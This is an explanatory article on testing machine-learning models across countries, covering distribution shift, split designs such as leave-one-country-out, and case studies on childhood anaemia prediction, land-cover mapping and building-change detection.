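# Testing models trained in one country on data from many others

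## What a split by country tests

Machine-learning models are often trained on data from one place. To test how well such a model performs elsewhere, its developers split the data by country, then train the model on data from one country and score it on data from the others.

Suppose a team builds a classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, to name household objects in photographs. They train it on 50,000 photographs from German homes, and it correctly labels 90% of another 5,000 from German homes. They then test it on photographs of the same kinds of objects from thirty other countries. It scores 88% in some countries and 60% in others.

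Researchers run versions of this invented case on real data. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier per country and tested each on the other countries. One of their image collections, Geo-YFCC, has more than 1.1 million Flickr samples from 62 countries. Another, GeoDE, provided 19 countries with at least 1,000 pictures each.

Most of the confusion about such results concerns the 90%, and clearing it up requires knowing what each batch of photographs was for.

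### The training, validation and test sets

The classifier learns from the training set, as an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The team builds a dozen versions with different settings and keeps whichever scores best on the photographs in the validation set. The team uses the test set only after that choice, and only to score the version it kept. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the hope behind all such holdout methods as getting a fresh sample.

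Once a team has used a validation set to choose between versions of a model, the set no longer counts as fresh data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that in competitions, where entrants submit a model, see its score on hidden data, and adjust the model, the score is accurate only when the model is independent of that data. The best of a dozen versions probably benefited from some luck, so the 90% is a little high even for Germany. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) say they were surprised that years of heavy reuse of public benchmarks had left the ranking of models largely intact. This bias has nothing to do with geography, and testing on a new batch of German photographs would reveal it.

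### What the IID assumption says

The holdout method assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. This distribution, $P(x,y)$, gives the probability of the input $x$ occurring with the label $y$. For the German team, it describes how often each kind of photograph appears with each label among all the photographs the team might have collected.

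A random split satisfies the assumption by construction. In the usual procedure, as the Stanford AI Lab describes it, researchers collect data points and assign them at random to training or test. Every photograph has the same chance of landing in the test set, so the two sets can differ only by luck, and the difference tends to shrink as the sets grow. This requires the photographs to be separate draws, which ten shots of one kettle are not. As Sculley and colleagues explain, a random split is useful because any correlation in the training data will appear in the test data with the same strength. If German kettles tend to stand in front of white tiles, and the classifier has partly learned to look for tiles, then tiles will help it on the validation photographs too.

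Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the inference formally. The score on held-out data is an average error over a finite number of examples. The quantity that it estimates is the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,],$$

where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ measures how wrong one answer is, and the average runs over everything that the distribution $P$ could produce. The estimate is sound if the held-out data are independent of the model, are IID, and are numerous enough. Somewhat weaker conditions can do; a random sample from an underlying population will serve in place of strict IID data. But there is always some population, and the score is about that population.

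In-distribution validation, which scores a model on held-out examples from the country that supplied the training data, works. With 5,000 photographs and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. The team therefore has a good estimate of how its classifier will do on new photographs from the kind of German homes the team visited, which might be only city flats.

The 90% becomes an overstatement when someone reads it as accuracy on household objects in general. The validation set estimates the expected error under $P_{\text{Germany}}$, but a customer in Kenya needs the expected error under $P_{\text{Kenya}}$, and the IID assumption does not specify how the two are related. Collecting another 50,000 validation photographs in Germany would shrink the 0.4-point uncertainty but would not help the customer estimate the error in Kenya.

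In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts. The 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each further test set changed the country, year or camera and kept the other two the same. A standard network, ResNet-50, got 27.2% wrong on unseen pictures from the training distribution, 28.6% wrong on pictures from an older camera, and 27.7% and 28.3% wrong on pictures from 2017 and 2018. It was wrong much more often on pictures from France, at 56.7%.

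The in-distribution figure therefore predicted results for other years and another camera well, which could not have been assumed in advance, but it predicted results for France poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues point to France's different architecture and shopfront design; they found no comparable visible differences between years or cameras. Some of the 56.7% may also arise because French shopfronts are hard for any model. The comparison can't rule this out, since it includes no network trained in France.

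The French test is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. It uses a non-IID split, in which the test set deliberately comes from a different distribution than the training set. To get such a split, the German team has to assign whole countries to either the training set or the test set. If the team had pooled its photographs from all thirty-one countries and split the pool at random, the split would have been IID despite the number of countries, and the score would have estimated performance on that mixture, with every country already represented in training.

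### Covariate, label and concept shift

Knowing that the Kenyan distribution differs from the German one leaves open how it differs. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models what students know, uses this identity to classify the standard kinds of shift. In each kind, one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

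In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. Suppose that most stoves in the German photographs are built-in electric hobs, and that in another country most are a single gas ring on a cylinder. People in either country would call both of them stoves, so the correct rule is the same. But the classifier learned the rule only where it had examples, so it has to extrapolate to gas rings. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, describes a common correction, which is to give more weight to the training examples that are relatively more common in the target data. But if gas rings had no chance of appearing in the training data, no finite weight can make up for their absence.

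*Label shift* is the converse, in which the class frequencies, $P(y)$, change but the members of each class look the same, so $P(x \mid y)$ stays fixed. Suppose street photographs from one country show nine bicycles for every moped, and those from another show the reverse. A classifier that recognises 95% of bicycles and 60% of mopeds in both countries has an accuracy of 91.5% in the first and 63.5% in the second. Its accuracy is lower in the second country only because mopeds are more common there. Dive into Deep Learning suggests assuming label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms, and covariate shift where the input causes the label.

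*Concept shift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ itself, meaning that the same input calls for a different label or a different probability of a label. A photograph of thinly sliced fried potatoes should be labelled "crisps" in Britain and "chips" in the United States. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example from newspapers, where the same articles count as local or world news depending on where the paper is. A model can apply what it learned perfectly and still be wrong under concept shift. Nobody can detect a pure concept shift from unlabelled inputs alone. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of swapping the labels for cats and dogs. The pictures would stay the same, so only new labels would reveal the change. For the same reason, no method can guarantee good results abroad without some assumption about how the countries are related.

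Real pairs of countries rarely differ by only one kind of shift. *BELDE* (2026), a land-cover dataset for Europe, is a fairly typical example. Its European images are on average 35% tree, 28% grass and 26% crop, while one of the test sets from elsewhere, BELDE-K, is 59% tree and 17% crop. That looks like label shift. Every model tested scored lower there than in Europe, but class frequencies may not be the only cause, because fields and forests may well look different from above in the new region. Scores also varied between destinations. The best F1-score, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 58.3% on BELDE-K and 66.4% on a second test set, BELDE-CA-NV.

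Zhang and colleagues found that, across pairs of countries in Geo-YFCC, the fall in accuracy followed differences in image features fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.71 (1 would mean that both put the pairs in exactly the same order). The correlation with geographic distance was much weaker, at 0.42. On GeoDE both correlations were weak, at 0.34 for image features and 0.17 for distance. The content of the pictures therefore seems to matter more than distance, although these correlations cannot separate covariate shift from label shift, because a country with more mopeds also has different-looking pictures.

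### Unseen countries and rare ones

A country can be missing from the training data or represented by only a few examples. People often conflate these two cases as geographic bias, but they require different tests.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, supply useful notation. They call a group of examples that share a distribution a domain; it might be a hospital, a wildlife camera or, as here, a country. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, and the training data are a mixture,

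$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d,$$

where the weight $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is the share of domain $d$. The test data are a mixture of the same form with other weights. If every test country has a training weight of zero, the problem is *domain generalization*. If every test country appears in training and only the proportions change, it is *subpopulation shift*.

The German classifier faces domain generalization in Kenya because its training data contains no Kenyan photographs. If 2% of the training photographs were Kenyan and the rest German, it would face subpopulation shift instead. Its developers could then detect the problem by scoring the Kenyan photographs in their validation set separately, and they could give Kenyan photographs more weight in training. Neither is possible without Kenyan photographs. Koh and colleagues typically measure the average error over the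 test distribution for domain generalization and the error on the worst domain for subpopulation shift.

A model can still score poorly on places that are in its training data. In one example from Koh and colleagues, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, though it was trained on data from both. The line between seen and unseen countries is also blurry. Koh and colleagues mention test domains that appear in training at a very low frequency, and a country with eleven photographs in a training set of a million is, for most practical purposes, unseen.

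### The 2017 finding

Concern about geography in image datasets goes back to *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), a short paper from Google Brain. It examined a 2011 release of ImageNet and the 2016 Open Images dataset, then two of the standard sources of training pictures. Of the Open Images pictures that the researchers could locate, more than 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%. In ImageNet, the American share was about 45%, and the Chinese and Indian shares were similar to those in Open Images.

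The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad to search the web for pictures from their own communities that matched given labels, and collected more pictures from 15 countries. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to mistake the Hyderabad pictures of bridegrooms for chain mail. Models also rated the correct label as less likely for pictures of bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan than for pictures of American bridegrooms.

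The comparison covered only a few categories of people, such as bridegrooms and police officers, and some categories showed little difference between countries. Shankar and colleagues reported likelihoods for those categories but not overall accuracy by country. India was barely represented in the training data, so the result applies to countries that are rare in the data and does not show what happens with countries that are absent from it.

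Newer datasets are also skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used captions to work out which countries pictures of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, came from in three large collections that developers use to train current image models. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the English-captioned samples, while African countries supplied 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. Language accounts for part of this, since South America's share was 26.4% among Spanish captions in one of the collections.

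Better models have not closed the gap between income groups either. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how models will do on new distributions, includes a check on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from four regions labelled with each household's income. The models its method favoured did better for every income group, but they gained more percentage points on richer households. Incomes vary both within and between countries, so some of the national differences found in a test by country are probably differences in wealth.

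## Choosing the training and test countries

A team that wants to test its model abroad first has to write down which countries the model is meant for, which people or places within them, and what it should do there. For example, a poor score in Kenya matters if the German classifier goes into an app sold worldwide, but not if the app is sold only in the European Union.

### The range of use

A model's purpose often determines where it has to work. One of Koh and colleagues' datasets pairs satellite pictures from 23 countries with survey measurements of household wealth. These surveys are expensive, so many poor countries have few of them, but satellites photograph every country. The model is meant for countries without surveys, so Koh and colleagues train on one group of countries and test on another. They also score urban and rural areas separately and use the lower score, so a model can't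 do well just by telling towns from villages.

Within the range, the most informative test countries are those least like the training country. Suppose a model learns from Python programs to describe what a program does. Testing it only on more Python can't show whether it has learned something about programs in general, but if it can also describe Java programs, it probably has. The Java test is fair only if the developers wanted a model for programs in general. For a Python tool, a better test is Python code written in an unfamiliar style and for unfamiliar purposes. Similarly, Vietnamese homes are a harder test of a worldwide household-object classifier than Austrian homes, and photographs of factory floors are not a relevant test.

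The developers have to decide which countries the task covers, because this can't be determined from the data. They should preferably decide before they see any scores, because afterwards they may be tempted to exclude the countries where the model did worst.

Koh and colleagues are more cautious about distance. They note that benchmarks usually keep training and test domains fairly similar, since no model can cope with arbitrary shifts. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare training methods, because a test that every method fails can't rank them. A company checking its own product doesn't need this limit. It can test on both near and distant countries, and it will learn more from the pattern of results across both groups than from either group alone.

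### Making labels and inputs comparable

Next come the labels. If German annotators call a stool a chair and Kenyan annotators don't, the classifier will lose points in Kenya for following its instructions. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, a collection of 232,400 pictures of 80 kinds of object in settings such as grass or water, work out how costly such disagreements are. Their settings are not countries, but the result applies to any two domains. For a model $h$,

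$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h) \;\ge\; M_{\text{concept}} - M_{\text{covariate}} - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's expected error in each domain. $M_{\text{concept}}$ measures how often the two domains' labelling rules disagree, using the domain with the higher rate, and $M_{\text{covariate}}$ is a distance between the two distributions of inputs. If two countries have identical pictures but label 30% of them differently, a model with 2% error in the first country must have at least 28% error in the second, whatever its training. Zhang, He and colleagues conclude that a good test of generalisation combines a large covariate shift with a small concept shift. This is close to asking for test data that differ greatly from the training data but still belong to the same task.

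The two shifts are harder to measure than to define. Zhang, He and colleagues estimate each domain's labelling rule with a network trained on that domain, so errors the network makes only because pictures are unfamiliar can be mistaken for disagreement between the labels. A more direct check is to have annotators from both countries label the same few hundred pictures.

The team should keep some differences between countries' labels, such as "crisps" and "chips". Relabelling the American pictures to match the British ones would hide a fault in the model that American users will notice. The model should also be given the country as an input, because it can't tell from the picture which word to use.

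Inputs must also match across countries, with the same units, the same picture size and the same questions in the same order. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) predicted childhood anaemia from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which use standard questionnaires in every country. Even so, every record from Jordan, Armenia and Bolivia lacks at least one predictor, possibly because those surveys left out a question.

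### When each country is a separate dataset

Harmonising has limits when somebody else collected the data. If each country's data comes from a separate dataset, the camera, the years and the labelling instructions also differ between countries, and any of these differences could cause a drop in the score.

The task in *FOTBCD* (Moubane, 2026) is to compare two overhead pictures of the same place, taken years apart, and mark the pixels where a building has appeared or disappeared. Moubane assembled 27,871 pairs of pictures from 28 French departments, trained on 25 departments and kept the other three for validation and testing. Within France the design is fairly clean, since one national mapping agency supplied all the pictures at the same resolution.

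For comparisons abroad, Moubane used two existing datasets, one from Texas and one from Christchurch, New Zealand. The score is intersection over union, the area that both the model and the label mark as changed divided by the area that either marks.

| Trained on | Tested on France | Tested on Texas | Tested on Christchurch |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.818 | 0.298 | 0.697 |
| Texas | 0.300 | 0.737 | 0.543 |
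| Christchurch | 0.342 | 0.730 | 0.894 |

Moubane takes these results as evidence that geographic variety in the training data helps a model to generalise. The Texas results do not fit this interpretation well. The French model had by far the most varied training data, but its score in Texas was the lowest in the table. The model trained on data from one city, Christchurch, did almost as well in Texas as the model trained on Texas data.

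Several things besides the country could be responsible. The Texan pictures come from Google Earth at half a metre per pixel, while the French and New Zealand ones are aerial photographs at 0.2 metres. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the Christchurch model still worked despite the change. The Texan labels focus on new construction, whereas the French ones also count demolitions, so the French model may be marked wrong in Texas when it correctly detects a demolished house. The Christchurch pictures show one city before and after the 2011 earthquake, while the French pairs start between 2014 and 2017 and end between 2021 and 2024. The three places differ in at least four ways, so it's impossible to tell from the table which difference matters.

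A team that collects its own data can avoid most of this by using one protocol everywhere, as the health surveys try to. With existing datasets, the team can look for overlap. If the German photographs include some from a second, cheaper camera, and the classifier does as badly on those as on the Kenyan ones, the camera is a more likely cause than the country. Hendrycks and colleagues' shopfront pictures allowed this kind of comparison.

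If customers in one country actually use worse cameras, the test should include that difference. The team should record it and avoid describing its effect as cultural.

### Splitting the data

The size of the training set is the next thing to equalise. Brima and colleagues had data on 9,987 children from Guatemala and 1,313 from Armenia. If a model trained on Guatemala does better in other countries, the reason may be something particular to Guatemala, or it may be that the model had more than seven times as many children to learn from. Cutting every country to 1,313 children would separate the two explanations but discard most of the data, so it is sensible to run the comparison with both the full and the reduced data. Size also needs to be equalised when comparing one country with a pool of fifteen. Training on a random sample from the pool, no larger than the single country's data, shows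 how much of the pool's advantage comes from variety.

Then the team has to find linked records, such as several photographs of one kitchen or several visits by one patient, and keep each linked group on one side of every split. The importance of this step is easy to underestimate. In *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022) collected 329,974 mood reports from 678 participants in eight countries, along with phone data such as movement and app use. They trained models to distinguish negative moods from the rest.

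They scored the models by AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of false alarms, as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. The area under it has a simpler meaning. If $s$ is the score that the model gives, $x^+$ a randomly chosen case and $x^-$ a randomly chosen non-case, then

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big).$$

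An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the model tends to rank cases below non-cases. AUC suits comparisons between countries because it doesn't depend on how common the cases are. It stays the same under pure label shift, while accuracy can change a lot, as it did with the bicycles and mopeds. The weakness of AUC is that it measures only ranking, so a model that doubles everybody's predicted risk in a new country keeps the same AUC.

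Meegahapola and colleagues trained and tested models within each country. When the people in the test set were absent from training, the average AUC was 0.51. The researchers then moved half of each test person's records into the training set, removed the same number of other records to keep its size constant, and tested on the remaining half. The average AUC rose to 0.85, and Denmark's rose from 0.41 to 0.83.

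They deliberately put records from the same people in both the training and test sets, to imitate an app that has already learned from its user. A team that splits all its records at random does the same thing by accident. It would then report 0.85 in the training country, find about 0.5 in other countries, and attribute the drop to the change of country, when the model had never worked for new people in any country.

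Samples from different countries can also be linked. A German tourist may post photos from both Germany and Kenya to the same account, taken with the same camera and reflecting the same taste in subjects. Neighbouring villages also resemble each other, and researchers disagree about how far apart samples have to be.

Mistakes are easier to make in preprocessing. Developers usually fill in missing values and rescale each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they compute the mean altitude over all sixteen countries, data from the Bolivian highlands influence a model that was supposed to be trained without Bolivian data. Brima and colleagues computed these quantities from the training data alone and applied them unchanged to the held-out data. Rescaling each test country by its own mean instead adapts the model using unlabelled local data. That is legitimate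 if the finished product could do it too, but the team should report it as adaptation.

The German team ends up with three sets for evaluation, besides its 50,000 training photographs:

- 5,000 photographs from other German homes, for validation in the training country;
- all the photographs from, say, six of the thirty foreign countries, for validation abroad;
- all the photographs from the remaining twenty-four, for the final test.

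It is best to draw the six validation countries at random from different parts of the world, since six neighbours of Germany would represent the rest poorly. Koh and colleagues similarly use a validation set that comes from different domains than the test set but has a comparable shift. Which validation set to use for choosing the final model is a separate question. The team should not use the twenty-four test countries until it has chosen that model.

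### One-to-many, leave-one-country-out and the full matrix

Developers commonly arrange the training and test countries in one of three ways. In a one-to-many test, they train on one country and test on each of the others. In a leave-one-country-out (LOCO) test, they train on every country but one, test on that one, and repeat the process for each country. In a full matrix, they repeat the one-to-many test with each country as the training country, and the diagonal shows each model's score on held-out data from the country it was trained on. Some papers, including the anaemia study, call training on single countries "reverse LOCO".

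| Design | Models to train for 16 countries | Scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-many | 1 | 15 abroad | How far does a model built on this country's data carry? |
| LOCO | 16 | 16 abroad | How would a model built on all our data do in one more country? |
| Full matrix | 16 | 240 abroad, 16 at home | Which countries' data work where, and is it mutual? |

LOCO is popular because it uses nearly all the data for training. Zhang, He and colleagues call it a compromise that researchers make because they have too few domains. They object that each trained model is tested on only one new distribution, whereas a deployed model may be used on any number of them. They prefer to fix the training domains and test the same model on several unseen ones.

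Keeping the training data fixed matters most for the spread of scores. On four unseen settings in *NICO++*, ordinary training averaged 77.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.05 percentage points between settings. MMLD, one of the specialised methods tested, had nearly the same average, 77.4%, but a standard deviation of only 1.57 points. Under leave-one-out, each score would have come from a model with different training data, so the spread would have reflected differences in training data as well as differences between settings.

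Part of this objection weakens as the number of countries grows. With four domains, any two LOCO models share two of their three training domains, but with sixteen countries they share fourteen of fifteen, and most of the variation in their scores will come from the test countries. The other part still holds, because the study produces sixteen models, each tested in one country, and its developers would probably ship a seventeenth, trained on all sixteen countries.

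Koh and colleagues raise a different concern, which bears on one-to-many tests. They require every dataset in their benchmark to offer "leverage", meaning training data from several domains, with each example marked by its domain, because a model needs some evidence of what varies. Pictures of wheat from only one country don't show whether the soil colour or the spacing of the plants will change in the next. So their wheat dataset provides training pictures from 18 photographic sessions in five countries and tests on other countries. Some training methods can't run without several marked domains. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between domains in the average and spread of a network's internal features.

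The argument is sound within limits, but the methods that Koh and colleagues tested made little use of the variety in the training countries. On the wealth data, predictions from ordinary training correlated at 0.45 with the survey figures in unseen countries. CORAL and two other methods that use the domain labels did no better, at 0.44, 0.43 and 0.39. Meegahapola and colleagues also found no clear benefit from variety. Their models trained on seven countries and tested on new people in the eighth had AUCs between 0.41 and 0.56 on the two-class task. That is weak evidence, though, because their models couldn't predict the moods of new people within a country either.

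Training on one country is therefore a poor way to compare methods designed to learn from many. It is still the right test when only one country has labelled data, as is common for a hospital system or a start-up. It is also a severe test, because the training data contains no variation between countries. A model that still does well in twenty-four other countries has very probably learned something that holds in all of them. Failure is weaker evidence about the learning method, because the training data may have lacked what the method needed. A full matrix of one-country models can also help to decide where to collect data next, which a LOCO test can't do because it pools the source countries.

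### The childhood anaemia study

Brima and colleagues ran all of these comparisons on the same data, which covered 68,856 children aged between 6 months and 5 years from 16 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Middle East. A child counted as anaemic if their haemoglobin level, adjusted for altitude, was below 11 grams per decilitre. The models predicted anaemia from information such as the child's age, height and recent illnesses, the mother's education, the household's wealth and the altitude of the home.

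They tried four models. Logistic regression gives each input a weight and adds up the results. XGBoost and LightGBM build a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained on many artificial tables. It reads the labelled examples and makes predictions without further training.

Brima and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation within each country, with each fifth of the data serving once as the test set. The AUCs range from 0.59 to 0.76 in their abstract but from 0.53 to 0.76 in their results section. The full table matches the results section, with a low of 0.529 for logistic regression in Liberia and a high of 0.764 for XGBoost in Armenia. The next lowest value is 0.596, so the abstract's range seems to leave out a single result.

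These within-country figures may also slightly overstate performance. The surveys record every child born to an interviewed woman in the previous five years, so many of the children are siblings. Brima and colleagues balanced the folds by anaemia status but don't mention keeping siblings in the same fold.

For the LOCO test the text gives a range of 0.58 to 0.69. The table is wider again, from 0.495 for logistic regression in Bolivia to 0.701 for XGBoost in Guatemala. Averaged over the 16 countries in the two tables, the AUC of each model falls when the test country is missing from training:

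| Model | Within country | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.633 |
| LightGBM | 0.665 | 0.621 |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| TabPFN | 0.685 | 0.630 |

The drops in performance are modest, but performance had little room to fall. Even in the country where they were trained, the models ranked an anaemic child above a healthy one only about two times in three.

The ranking of the models also changes. TabPFN had the highest AUC in 12 of the 16 countries when it trained on local data. Under LOCO, logistic regression, the simplest of the four models, had the highest AUC outright in 10. Brima and colleagues describe the differences between models under LOCO as small, with overlapping confidence intervals in every country. This holds for most countries, but in Ghana logistic regression scored 0.668 and LightGBM 0.569, and their intervals are far apart. A developer who chose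 a model by its within-country score would usually have picked TabPFN, and in Ghana that choice would have lowered the AUC by about 0.075.

A simple model can also perform poorly in a new country. In Bolivia, logistic regression did no better than chance, while the other three models scored between 0.638 and 0.658. One possible reason is altitude, which was among the strongest predictors. Logistic regression applies the same weight to altitude however high the village is, and few children in the other countries probably lived as high as those in the Bolivian Andes. Missing answers in the Bolivian survey may also explain the result.

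The one-to-many tests covered 240 ordered pairs of countries for each model. Most AUCs fell between 0.55 and 0.72, generally lower and more variable than under LOCO. The results section includes AUCs as low as 0.40, for logistic regression, although the discussion mentions only values approaching 0.50. An AUC of 0.40 is worse than chance, so reversing the model's ranking would improve it. Some of LOCO's advantage presumably comes from its larger training sets, which had at least 58,869 children, compared with at most 9,987 for the one-country models.

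A model trained in one country could perform well in a second, even when a model trained in the second performed badly in the first. Models trained on data from Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia transferred well to other countries, while those trained on data from Armenia or Jordan transferred poorly. Brima and colleagues suggest that models learn more from larger and more varied populations, where anaemia has many causes.

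Variety may explain why some countries were better training sources than others, but sample size explains it poorly. Bolivia was a good source with only 2,233 children, the third-smallest sample, while Jordan was a poor one with 4,209, more than Ghana. Survey years also differ, from 2008 in Bolivia to 2024 in Malawi. Only Armenia, Jordan and Bolivia have a predictor missing from every record, but this can't fully explain the difference either, because Bolivia was a good source.

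Part of the asymmetry arises because anaemia is harder to predict in Liberia than in Guatemala, even with local data. The within-country AUCs are at most 0.61 in Liberia and at least 0.71 in Guatemala. A model trained in Guatemala and tested in Liberia will therefore tend to score lower than one trained in Liberia and tested in Guatemala, even if the two countries' data are equally good for training.

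## Why accuracy in the training country does not carry over

A drop in accuracy from 90% in Germany to 60% abroad usually has one or more of four causes. The classes may occur in different proportions abroad, the inputs may look different from the German ones, the classifier may rely on a pattern that holds only in Germany, or the labels may mean something different. The overall German validation score does not reveal any of these causes. They can also have similar effects on test accuracy, although per-class scores help distinguish some of them.

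### Changed class frequencies

Accuracy is an average over classes. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the test set, and the model correctly labels a fraction $r_k$ of its members (the recall of that class), then accuracy is $A = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$. In another country the shares become $\pi'_k$ and the recalls $r'_k$. Subtracting $A$ from $A'$, and adding and subtracting $\sum_k \pi'_k r_k$ along the way, gives

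$$A' - A = \sum_k (\pi'_k - \pi_k)\,r_k \;+\; \sum_k \pi'_k\,(r'_k - r_k).$$

The first sum is the effect of the new class mix, with recalls held at their old values. The second is the effect of changes in recall, weighted by the new mix.

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, and recognises 90% of chairs and 70% of stools. In the training country, where chairs make up 80% of the pictures, its accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. In a second country, where chairs make up 20%, its accuracy is 74%. The classifier's recall for each label is unchanged, so the whole 12-point drop comes from the different mix of labels. If its recall for chairs also falls to 70% in the second country, perhaps because many chairs there are moulded plastic, accuracy falls to 70%. The different mix still accounts for 12 points of the drop, and the lower recall accounts for the other 4.

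This split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the recalls before the frequencies would attribute all 16 points to recall, because once both recalls are 70%, the class mix no longer matters. Both answers are valid, so a team should state which order it used. The order in the formula is practical because the team can measure the old recalls at home. If it knows roughly how common chairs and stools will be in its Kenyan users' photographs, it can calculate the first sum before collecting any of them. The overall validation score does not show the problem, because the validation photographs have the German mix, but the team can predict it from the validation recalls for each class.

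If only the proportions of the classes differ between countries, the recall for each class does not change. AUC does not change either, because it compares a random case with a random non-case, regardless of how many there are of each. Recall and AUC change only if the distributions within the classes, $P(x \mid y)$, differ.

The model's probabilities do go wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture $x$ shows a chair are

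$$\frac{P(\text{chair} \mid x)}{P(\text{stool} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{chair})}{P(x \mid \text{stool})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{chair})}{P(\text{stool})}.$$

When the share of chairs falls from 80% to 20%, the last factor falls from 4 to 1/4, so the correct odds for every picture are a sixteenth of what they were. Suppose the classifier was well calibrated in Germany, so that 90% of the pictures it rated 90% likely to be chairs were chairs. Abroad it still gives such pictures 90%, but only 36% of them are chairs. Dividing all the odds by 16 would fix this without changing the order of the pictures, so AUC is unaffected.

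Accuracy can even rise while a model becomes less useful. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which examined 30 medical image tasks, gives the example of a classifier that catches 80% of malignant cases and correctly clears 90% of benign ones. When the share of malignant cases drops from half to a tenth, the classifier's accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, but the share of cases it flags as malignant that really are malignant falls from 89% to 47%. Its Matthews correlation, a measure of how well predictions and true labels agree, also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56.

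### Land cover in Europe, South Korea and the United States

The land-cover dataset *BELDE* provides a real case with a large change in class mix. Its 17 models learned from European satellite images and then labelled every pixel in images from South Korea (BELDE-K) and from California and Nevada (BELDE-CA-NV). These are the results in per cent for MaxViT, one of the two best models:

| Test region | Accuracy | Recall | F1-score |
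|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 88.4 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| South Korea | 82.5 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| California and Nevada | 65.7 | 69.8 | 66.4 |

MaxViT has a much higher accuracy in South Korea than in the American states, but a lower F1-score. Accuracy counts every pixel equally, and 59% of the South Korean land is tree cover, which the model recognises very well in Europe. The recall and F1-score appear to be unweighted averages over the seven classes, so tree cover counts no more than bare ground.

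Splitting the drop in accuracy by class requires the recall for each class, which *BELDE* does not give. It does give MaxViT's European F1-score for each class. Weighted by the European class shares, these scores average 88.6%, almost exactly the real accuracy, so they are a good stand-in for recall. Weighted by the South Korean shares, they average between 89% and 91%, depending on how the remaining land is split between grass and shrub. The new class mix alone should therefore have raised accuracy slightly. Accuracy instead fell by 6 points, so the model must have got worse at recognising some classes.

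Average recall in South Korea fell from 83.6% to 57.9%, and a change in class frequencies alone can't cause that. The worst losses were probably in grass, shrub and bare ground. Together these cover only about 8% of the South Korean land, so the model could do badly on them without losing much accuracy. In California and Nevada, by contrast, accuracy fell more than average recall. The class mix probably did hurt accuracy there, because much of Nevada is shrubland, and shrub makes up only 1% of the European data and is MaxViT's weakest class.

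*BELDE* can't show why recall fell. Different cameras are an unlikely cause, because all the images come from the same satellite programme and were processed the same way. The labels all come from one worldwide map, though its errors may vary by region. The land within each class may also differ between regions. *BELDE* merges snow and ice into "barren" and wetlands into "grass", so much of Europe's barren land may be Alpine snow, while Nevada's is desert. The split by class counts such a difference as a loss of recall, although it is a change in the mix of land types within a class.

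### Unfamiliar inputs

If a classifier's training examples of hobs are all electric, its label for a gas ring depends on how the learning algorithm happened to generalise, and may be "lamp" because of the flame. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes the same problem in lending, where a sound credit model can become less accurate because its new applicants are of a kind that was rare in its training data, even though how their circumstances relate to their risk of default has not changed.

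The validation set can't reveal this, because it has no gas rings either. In the test results, recall falls for the classes whose appearance has changed and holds up for the others. Within a class, the errors should be concentrated among the pictures least like the German ones. (Some foreign pictures are also harder for any model, wherever it was trained.)

A team can check for unfamiliar inputs without any labels. *Geospatial Vector Geometry as a Native Spatial Modality for Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for a model trained on the outlines of areas on Chinese maps and tested on the United States and Singapore. The American areas were moderately larger than the Chinese ones, but their outlines were about as complex. Singapore's outlines were more complex, so the model had to process longer sequences. Such a comparison shows where accuracy might drop but not by how much, because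 a model may be insensitive to the property that changed.

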